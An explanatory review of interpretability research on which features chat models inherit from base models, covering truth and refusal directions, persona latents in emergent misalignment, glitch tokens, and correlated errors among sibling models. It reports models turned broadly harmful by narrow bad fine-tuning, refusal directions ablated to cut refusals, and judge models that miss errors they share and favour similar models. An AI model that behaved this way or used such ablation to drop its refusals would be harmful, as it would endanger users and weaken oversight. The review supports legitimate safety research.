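To find where a model stores a fact, Du and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Four labelled examples came before each statement, so that the model would answer TRUE or FALSE. The researchers ran the false statement, replaced the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the true statement, and calculated

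M = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

A high M means the replaced activation carries information that makes the model call the statement true. Repeating the replacement at every layer and token, and averaging over many pairs, gives a map of where the relevant knowledge is. To simplify the maps, the team set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and divided the upper half into ten steps from 0.1 to 1.

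In the Llama family, the base model's maps correlated with those of its two descendants at 0.98 or more for all seven sets of statements, including one made from facts in the Tulu training data. The Mistral correlations were at least 0.97, except for one of −0.08. In that case, the fine-tuned model usually answered TRUE to false statements even without patching, so the test could not locate anything.

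These correlations are weaker evidence of inheritance than they seem. Patching had an effect mainly at the subject, the object and the last token, so some of the agreement may come from sentence layout. Setting low values to zero also makes the models agree exactly at most other positions. Comparing Llama with Mistral would provide a baseline, since both have 32 layers and the city statements have the same arrangement of tokens in both families. If these unrelated models also had very similar maps, the correlation within a family would be much weaker evidence of inheritance.

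Du and colleagues also patched activations between models. Patching from the base model into its fine-tuned versions almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The failures are harder to interpret, because replacing the whole residual stream at a token also brings in everything else that fine-tuning changed there, which could disrupt the base model. In the entity-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues, activations from fine-tuned models worked in the base model, but they replaced only the outputs of selected attention heads.

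### A truth direction that carries over

Du and colleagues computed a truth direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, at layer 12 of Llama and layer 13 of Mistral. In the Llama family, the base model's direction had a high cosine similarity with the directions of both models trained from it. The researchers then tested whether the base model's direction could replace the later models' own directions.

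One test used the direction as a probe to separate true statements from false ones. The other added or subtracted the direction to change the model's answer. For false statements, the researchers measured the effect of steering as

effect = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. If steering raises P from −0.8 to 0.7, for example, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. A perfect reversal scores 1. A matching formula covers true statements.

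The results for Meta's chat model are below. In each row, the researchers found the direction using the other five sets of statements.

| Statements tested | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
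| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's truth direction worked about as well as the chat model's own, and the results were similar for the Tulu version and Mistral's chat model. The truth direction therefore keeps at least its orientation and its effect after fine-tuning. Since the base direction works in both fine-tuned Llama models, they also share it with each other.

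However, these statements are short and unambiguous, and the model is prompted to judge them. A chat model might represent truth the same way its base model does but make little use of that representation when writing a long answer to an open question.

### Refusal directions

Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each model in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They removed this direction while the model read harmful requests, which should make it refuse less, and added it on harmless requests, which should make it refuse more. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". The table shows refusal rates on 100 requests of each kind.

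| Direction used | Tulu version, harmful, direction removed | Tulu version, harmless, direction added | Meta's chat model, harmful, direction removed | Meta's chat model, harmless, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| The model's own | 79% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| The Tulu version's | as above | as above | 36% | 98% |
| The base model's | 99% | 85% | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction has almost no effect on Meta's chat model, and it has low cosine similarity with the directions from both fine-tuned models. Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version doesn't transfer well.

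However, the base direction made the Tulu version refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests. In a small Qwen model, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 per cent, close to the 4 per cent reached by removing the chat model's own direction. The researchers describe the transfer in Qwen as unsuccessful, but that is true only of adding the direction. In Gemma 2 9B, neither adding nor removing the base direction had much effect.

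The low cosine in Llama may partly come from how the team measured it. They chose the best token position for each model separately, and it differed across all three Llama models. The base model also received its instructions in a plainer format. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the position was the same in both Gemma models and the direction still didn't transfer.

Refusal directions transfer better from the chat model to the base model than the reverse. Du and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a chat model's refusal direction can make its base model refuse. This suggests that the base model's later layers can already turn such a direction into a refusal, and that fine-tuning mainly makes the model activate it on harmful requests, as the feature-drift study also concluded. Backtracking seems to differ, because the base model had the direction but lacked the later computation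 that acts on it.

The third row of the table compares two models fine-tuned from the same base. Removing the Tulu version's refusal direction from Meta's chat model cut refusals from 98 to 36 per cent, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95 per cent. The two fine-tuned models share something about refusal that the measured base direction doesn't capture. If each model's direction had a cosine of 0.2 with the base direction and the two were otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other would be only 0.04. Similar training data may have led both models to build similar refusal mechanisms, or both may use a feature that the base model has but seldom activates on harmful requests.

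### Confidence and entropy neurons

Chat models tend to be more confident in their answers than their base models, and often too confident. Du and colleagues tested whether a change in entropy neurons could explain this. An entropy neuron has large output weights but favours no particular token. It acts through the rescaling step at the end of the network, so it can make the model more or less certain without changing which token is most likely.

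To identify these neurons, the team took the quarter of neurons in the last MLP with the largest output weights. For each one, they calculated

variance over the vocabulary of cos(w, u_token)

Here w is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and u_token is the output vector for a given token. A low variance means that the neuron raises or lowers the logits of all tokens by similar amounts. The ten neurons with the lowest variance counted as entropy neurons.

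In five comparisons between a base model and a descendant, eight to ten of the ten entropy neurons were the same, and their weights had hardly changed. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't explain the models' difference in confidence. But they compared only the neurons' weights, and training could have changed the neurons' activity without changing their weights much, as it did with the toxic neurons in GPT-2. Comparing activity on the same text would be a better test.

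### Persona features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning can change a model's whole manner as well as fairly specific judgments such as those about truth and refusal. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model to be harmful in a narrow area can make it harmful more generally. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions.

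The team suspected that the relevant features had formed in pretraining. They therefore trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, using the model's middle layer, and ran it on GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They then narrowed down the latents as follows:

1. They measured how much each latent's average activation rose on 44 test prompts, and kept 1,000 candidates.
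2. They added each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour. The steering had to be weak enough that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.
3. They subtracted the same ten directions from the harmful models' activations.

Adding the directions made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them made the harmful models misbehave less. Together, these results are good evidence that the latents help control the behaviour.

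The latent with the strongest effect is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because a character who gives bad advice makes the training answers more likely. But the model also takes on the character's other habits, so it becomes harmful more broadly.

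Two other experiments support this explanation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. Since a reward carries so little information, the model probably already had most of what it needed to behave this way. Fine-tuning on bad advice also made a version of GPT-4o without safety training broadly harmful, so the effect isn't just a loss of refusal.

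The study can't establish exactly what came from the base model, because GPT-4o had already been fine-tuned for chat. It says more about what models fine-tuned from the same starting point share, since all the harmful models were trained from GPT-4o. A rise in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, whatever field the training data came from.

The fine-tuned models also differed from one another. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction more strongly, while those trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Models trained on insecure code had the most distinctive mixture of latents and were more likely to talk about control or violating privacy, whereas models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

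The toxic persona latent also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests detected no misbehaviour at that level. Misbehaviour appeared once bad examples made up about 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data. Two sibling models can therefore behave alike in tests even though fine-tuning has changed one internally.

### Whether siblings share one misalignment direction

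In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues claimed that models trained on different harmful data converge on almost the same direction for misalignment, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether this holds for a wider range of training data. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter chat models on harmful advice, insecure code and unpopular tastes in things such as music. They also rewrote some of the datasets as code without changing their content.

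| Parent model | Training data of the two siblings | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

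Models fine-tuned from the same base model on conversational data have similar directions, but the directions are much less similar when one of the models was trained on code. The format affects the similarity even when the content is the same. Changing the format from advice to code, or the reverse, also reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in the Olmo model trained on code raised it to 15.28 per cent. A safeguard built from one version's direction could therefore make another version more harmful. A control with a random direction would help show how much of the increase is specific to the direction from the code-trained model.

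This result and the OpenAI study's finding that one latent rose in every misaligned sibling could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The misalignment direction is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless answers, so it also includes differences in style and subject. If two such directions each had a cosine of 0.3 with a shared component and were otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them would be only 0.09, even though the shared component could strongly affect both models.

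Models fine-tuned from the same chat model can also share components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They copied one attention head's output at a time from each harmful model into the original chat model and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards that model's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five by this measure for all three harmful models. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number would be about 0.001.

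They then replaced the output of each harmful model's top five heads with the original chat model's output and counted how often it gave coherent but misaligned answers:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads matter most in the finance and sports models; in the medical model, more than half of the misaligned answers remained. The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between sibling models. On average, a sibling's heads had 59 to 119 per cent of the effect of the model's own heads on its preference between a harmful and a harmless answer. This is direct evidence that the heads have similar functions in each sibling.

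The test used only nine prompts, and the medical model wrote all the answers the models chose between. All three models were also trained on advice, the kind of data for which Li and colleagues found similar directions. Adding a model trained on insecure code would show whether the shared heads depend on the format of the training data.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Only this description changed, so it caused the differences in the activations. Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of difference in each of four fields and measured how much these sets overlapped, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. The average was 0.51,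 compared with about 0.0008 (4/5,120) for random directions.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original chat model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. In sibling models that separately underwent harmful fine-tuning, the corresponding directions had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a random baseline.

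These strong effects suggest that harmful fine-tuning uses something the parent already had. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so the intervention may have blocked the training itself and not only its wider effects. The parent was also a chat model, so Nadaf leaves open whether the structure dates from pretraining.

### How far fine-tuning selects a character

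These results fit a broader theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic set out in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict the next words of a story or an online argument, a base model has to represent the people involved, including their goals and personalities. Fine-tuning then develops one such character, the Assistant, which answers users. On this view, a chat model's behaviour depends largely on traits that the base model could already represent.

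Marks and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 as evidence from inside models. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found "persona vectors", directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Both prompts and fine-tuning shift a model along these vectors. The vectors decompose into SAE features that respond to related ideas in pretraining text. The vector for evil, for instance, includes features for insults and psychological manipulation.

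Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction with the Assistant persona at one end, close to those of helpful professionals. Steering a chat model toward the other end makes it less consistent in identifying as an AI assistant. The same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent people with similar traits. This is more direct evidence of inheritance than the experiments on GPT-4o or Qwen chat models, because Lu and colleagues also studied models before any fine-tuning.

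The theory could also explain some behaviour that developers probably didn't train deliberately. Claude models sometimes express distress at repeated harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Marks and colleagues think the models inherit such language from human characters. This is plausible, but the evidence is behavioural and doesn't identify which internal features produce the language.

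Li and colleagues object to using personas to explain emergent misalignment. For 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, they measured the distance from each test prompt to the training data in the parent model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful for prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They calculated this figure from averages over groups of prompts at the best layer for each model, so distance would predict individual answers less well.

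Li and colleagues then compared this pattern with chat models that had only been told to act evil. On a wider set of prompts, four models trained on insecure code had an average correlation of −0.75, while the instructed models averaged −0.08. They conclude that harmful fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to a general evil persona. But the instructed models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so their average combines strong correlations in opposite directions.

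The experiment rules out a simple version of the persona theory, in which fine-tuning makes one character equally active on every prompt. The results would still fit a more flexible version, in which fine-tuning strengthens a character mainly on prompts like those in the training data. Sibling models would then share the character but misbehave on different prompts.

Selection also can't account for everything a chat model learns. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders have found chat-specific features, and warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find inherited features more often and overestimate how much chat models reuse from their base models.

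One of their own experiments suggests that fine-tuning creates preferences related to the Assistant. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue, rather than answer, an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude gave an 88 per cent probability to the result that led to the dice problem and 1 per cent to the other. Across 50 versions of the test, the chat model generally gave a higher probability to the outcome it preferred, while its base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability.

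The base model presumably had the concepts needed to tell the two tasks apart, but it didn't use them to predict the coin's outcome. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected existing concepts to a new preference, which affected text outside the Assistant's own answers. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have influenced the model's other predictions, though they also consider that the model may have preferences apart from any character.

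Refusal probably also combines inheritance and new learning. A base model can represent harm and can refuse when steered, but fine-tuning determines which requests trigger a refusal. Models fine-tuned from the same base may therefore represent a dangerous request in much the same way and still differ in whether they refuse it.

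## When a shared feature produces a shared blind spot

Siblings that represent a request in the same way can still respond differently, so whether they share a blind spot depends on what causes the error. There are four main possibilities:

| Cause of the error | Should siblings share it? | Further training that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The base model never learned a distinction | Yes, unless one sibling learned it later | Examples in which the distinction changes the right answer |
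| The base model learned a wrong association | Usually, unless later data contradicted it | Examples that contradict that association |
| The model represents the right answer, or its own doubt, but the output doesn't use it | Only if neither sibling's training made the connection | Examples that reward using it, perhaps only a few |
| Fine-tuning created the error | Only if the siblings' training was similar | Different fine-tuning data, or a fresh start from the base model |

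A model that represents its own doubt doesn't strictly have a blind spot, but someone who sees only its answers can't tell the difference.

### Missing and unused distinctions

Suppose we split a model at some layer. Let r(x) be its representation of an input x at that layer, and let g be the later computation that turns r(x) into an answer. Two sibling models, A and B, have the same r but different later computations, g_A and g_B.

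Suppose the right answer is "yes" to question x₁ and "no" to question x₂. If the shared representation is the same for both, so that r(x₁) = r(x₂), any later layers g will give both questions the same answer, and each sibling will get at least one wrong. Retraining only the later layers can't fix this. But sibling A might answer "yes" to both questions and sibling B "no" to both. A would then be wrong only on x₂ and B only on x₁, so they would share the confusion without failing on the same question.

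If r(x₁) and r(x₂) differ, some g gives the right answer to both, so whether a sibling errs depends on its g, which its own fine-tuning can change. Real siblings share r only approximately, but the contrast still matters because a distinction missing from r limits every sibling, whereas each sibling's training determines whether it uses a distinction that r contains.

### Tokens the base model hardly saw

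The clearest example of a missing distinction comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers can build its vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model, so some tokens almost never occur in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looked for these under-trained tokens in many models. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which can make a model behave strangely when it appears in a prompt.

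Each token has its own input vector, and training adjusts that vector only when the token occurs in the text. (Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly, is an exception.) The input vector of a token that never occurs therefore stays close to its random starting value. The token's output vector u, which determines how likely the model is to write it, does change. At each position, the gradient of the loss with respect to u is

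(p − y) h

where h is the final activation, p is the probability the model gives to the token, and y is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 if it doesn't. For a token that never occurs, y is always 0, so every step pushes u away from h. All unseen tokens get pushed in much the same direction, which makes it hard for the model to write any of them or to tell them apart.

If neither sibling's fine-tuning data contains a token the base model never learned, both keep the base model's uninformative input vector for it almost unchanged. They keep it exactly if they are fine-tuned with an adapter that doesn't change the input vectors. We should therefore expect a chat model to fail on the tokens its base model never learned.

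There is little direct evidence that a shared feature produces a shared blind spot, because none of the studies here compares a base model with its own chat version token by token. Land and Bartolo found that Rakuten 7B shares under-trained tokens with Mistral 7B, the model it derives from, and that Mistral's "medium" model fails on tokens that are under-trained in Llama 2. The medium model may descend from Llama 2, or it may only use the same vocabulary.

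In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked several chat models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They called a token a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Llama 2 13B Chat and Vicuna-13B shared 955 glitch tokens, an overlap of 41.76 per cent. If that figure is the share of all tokens on which either model failed, chance alone would produce at most about 82 shared glitch tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000.

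This is weak evidence of inheritance, though. Vicuna-13B may not share a base model with the Llama 2 model, because some versions of it started from the first Llama and others from Llama 2. More importantly, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat shared 1,070 glitch tokens, when chance would account for at most about 142. Meta pretrained those two separately, so neither inherited its weights from the other. A common vocabulary and common training data seem to be enough to produce many shared failures.

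Many of these glitch tokens are also not under-trained, including "wurden", an ordinary German word. Vicuna-13B's glitch tokens make up about 3.7 to 3.9 per cent of all tokens in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations like those used to train Vicuna. The most common of them must have appeared many times in its fine-tuning data, so lack of exposure can't explain why it fails on those.

### What the model knows behind a bad token

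A model can fail on a token even when it has learned what the token refers to. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. When the tokenizer encodes the name as one token, the model describes a game about building forts. When the user writes "fort awesome" with a space, the tokenizer splits it into normal tokens and the model describes the icon library.

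The team used this to repair glitch tokens without changing any weights. They replaced each one with another sequence of tokens that spells the same text. Across ten models, this fixed 85.10 per cent of the glitch tokens. In most cases, then, the problem was the token itself, since the model could handle the same text when it was spelled with other tokens.

The 85 per cent figure depends on choosing the best replacement separately for each token. Tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, and a simpler repair undoes the last merge. That fixed only 36.82 per cent of glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40.73 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B. It also broke 9.73 and 6.48 per cent of the normal tokens, since some of them are built from the same pieces. For example, removing "rastructure" in the Qwen model also prevents the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure".

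Further training can in principle supply what a token lacks, but it may weaken the model's other abilities. *GlitchProber* (2024) describes an attempt to repair Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on 3,000 examples of repeating text, which noticeably weakened its mathematics and coding. A more targeted method, which Tang and colleagues compare with their own, edits only the input vectors of the affected tokens. If a developer applied either repair to just one sibling, that model would no longer share the failure with the others.

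### Entities the model doesn't know

A second example is doubt that a model represents but may not express. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

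The team then ran SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, trained on the base models, at the last token of each name. For each latent they calculated

separation score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

A score of 1 would mean that the latent is active on every unknown entity and on no known one. Reversing the subtraction finds latents for known entities. To find a general latent of each kind, the team ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the top one. In Gemma 2 2B, the best latent for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the best latent for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". The best latents were in the middle layers.

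Google trained Gemma's chat versions to decline to answer when they lack information. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used the base model's latents to steer the chat model while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, while strengthening the known-entity latent made it decline slightly less often than it did without steering. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

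The added steering vector was about twice as long as the activation, so it could have disturbed much else. As a control, the researchers steered with random latents at the same strength. A separate test is more convincing because it adds nothing to the activation. The researchers changed the chat model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction. The model then declined to answer far less often, so its refusals had evidently depended on that direction.

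The unknown-entity latent also affects how the model recalls facts. Some attention heads in Gemma 2 2B copy facts from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to names the model doesn't know. Strengthening the latent reduced these heads' attention to the name even when the entity was well known. This suggests that the latent already had a role in recalling facts, and that fine-tuning also gave it a role in declining to answer.

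### What siblings would share in their overconfidence

If siblings inherit these latents, they should treat mostly the same names as unfamiliar, but they may respond to those names differently. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, and it favoured "yes", even though its latents distinguish known from unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity latent moved the answer slightly further towards "yes", so the latent has some influence on the answer, but evidently not enough to make it correct.

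Suppose the inherited feature misses 20 per cent of unknown entities, and both siblings always guess when it does. When the feature does mark an entity as unknown, sibling A still guesses 10 per cent of the time and sibling B 50 per cent, independently of each other. Then:

- A guesses on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28 per cent of unknown entities.
- B guesses on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent.
- Both guess on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 24 per cent.

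If the two models' guesses were independent, both would guess on only about 17 per cent (0.28 × 0.60). The excess comes entirely from entities that the shared feature fails to mark. Training B to be more cautious would reduce its other guesses, but the 20 per cent would remain until training improved the feature. Siblings are therefore most likely to be overconfident together about things that only seem familiar, such as an invented name close to a real one. Ferrando and colleagues left out entities that the model knew only partly, so their results don't show how common this is.

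A chat model can also represent doubt about an answer and give it anyway. One latent in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. On questions the model didn't decline, the latent's activation just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The latent therefore gives some warning of the model's errors, but not a reliable one. This SAE was trained on the chat model, so the result doesn't establish that other models fine-tuned from the same base would have the same latent.

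Sibling models may also inherit a tendency to answer even when they don't know. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that distinguish false answers from true ones in six chat models. Each model answered every trivia question ten times, and the researchers kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. A simple classifier then selected fewer than 0.1 per cent of the neurons, based on how much each contributed to the MLP's output. On new trivia questions, it identified false answers with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers using random neurons.

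Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more compliant, so that they more often accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave in to a user's mistaken objection and obeyed harmful instructions. The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models without retraining, scoring above 0.86 for the Mistral models on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons acquire this role in pretraining and that instruction tuning mostly preserves it.

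The transfer result supports that conclusion better than the comparison of weights does. In most of the models, the neurons' weights had changed less than average, but the difference was fairly small except in one Mistral model. A neuron can also keep its weights and become much less active, as the toxic neurons in GPT-2 did. The neurons may also respond partly to obscure subjects rather than to false answers, since a model probably gets obscure questions wrong more often. Running one sibling's classifier on another would directly test whether they share the tendency.

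### Wrong associations and errors from fine-tuning

A base model can represent a subject clearly and still have learned something false about it, perhaps because the error is common in its training text. Two models fine-tuned from it should then both repeat the error with confidence, and since the base model's truth direction carries over, both may also represent the false claim as true. Removing the error takes examples that contradict it. Even then, fine-tuning may only cover the error with something like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, and further training could bring it back. Weaknesses deliberately planted in a base model can also survive later training.

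In practice it is hard to separate errors learned in pretraining from those that fine-tuning creates. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They compared a model's answers to two versions of a question that differ only in an element meant to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no systematic effect. These are some results for OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and Google's older T5-11B:

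| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuning had appeared to create nearly all of these biases. The researchers found this by fine-tuning each base model on both its own data and the other's, using three random seeds for each combination, and scoring the resulting models on 32 biases. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned gave a similar result.

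Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out or modifies. That would explain the base models' low scores. A simpler explanation is that the base models don't understand the questions well enough to answer consistently, and random answers average out to a score near zero. Either way, models fine-tuned from the same base could share an error that the base doesn't visibly make, so testing the base alone could miss it.

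The evidence for an inherited bias is still only behavioural. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so models with the same base could resemble each other for reasons unrelated to what they learned in pretraining. The comparison between Llama and Mistral is more informative because those models are closer in both respects.

Fine-tuning can also make models with the same base differ. *MindScope* (2024) reports that the Vicuna models it tested, which derive from Llama 2, generally showed more cognitive biases than the Llama 2 models. Because these models share a base, the difference must come from later training.

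### Whether shared features imply shared errors

The argument that siblings share blind spots starts from the persistence of the base model's features. That persistence is well supported for common features, but some of the most plausible shared blind spots come from features the base model lacks. Both siblings will still lack such a feature only if neither one's training supplies it. We have to examine the training data to find out, because we can't learn this from measuring how well existing features survive.

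An SAE trained on the base model can't reveal the gap either. If two inputs produce the same activation, the SAE gives them the same latents, because the activation is all it receives. It may reconstruct both models' activations very well while having no latent for the distinction the models fail to make. To find the gap, researchers need information from outside the model, such as a systematic test of every token or a different model that makes the distinction.

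Circuits that persist through fine-tuning are a reason to expect shared errors only where fine-tuning doesn't change the relevant connection. For example, fine-tuning could connect the unknown-entity latent to declining to answer in one sibling model. That single connection could change the model's answer to every question about an obscure person, even if fine-tuning added no new features and left the circuit for recalling facts mostly intact.

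Researchers would have to show separately for each kind of error that a descendant's mistakes come from what it inherited. One test is to take questions that both siblings get wrong, freeze one sibling's layers up to the middle, and train only the later layers on half of the questions. If the model then also gets the other half right, and the training examples didn't give away those answers, the frozen layers already represented the information it needed. If it doesn't improve, the information may be missing from them. Running the same test on the base model would help show whether the siblings inherited the gap.

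## How often descendants of one base make the same errors

By comparing models' answers, researchers can test whether siblings fail together more often than unrelated models of similar ability.

### From correlation to joint errors

Suppose that two models each err on a fraction p of questions, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the share of questions both models would get wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the excess over that share, which reaches p(1 − p) when ρ is 1 and the models err on exactly the same questions. If each model errs on 10 per cent of questions, both err on 1 per cent when ρ is 0, and on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4 per cent when ρ is 0.6.

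Suppose one model checks another and misses every error that it would have made itself. It then misses 10 per cent of the first model's errors when ρ is 0, but 64 per cent when ρ is 0.6.

Correlated errors also make it less useful to ask several models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent models a group of n is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

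where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs. They had five open models judge which of two answers was better, using two kinds of prompt for each. The errors of these ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If two independent models are each 90 per cent accurate, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions. At 50 per cent accuracy, the figure is only 50 per cent. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

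error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. When the models are equally accurate, error consistency is the same as ρ. However, it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected this with a measure called CAPA, which uses the probability that each model gives to each answer option:

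observed = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o)

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(m − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right option, and m is the number of options. If there are four options and both averages are 0.7, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

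Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's written answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's. The Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent for the smaller Qwen model.

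The study doesn't isolate the effect of a shared base model. It marks which pairs belong to the same family, but developers normally pretrain each size separately, so the 7B and 72B Qwen models probably don't share a base.

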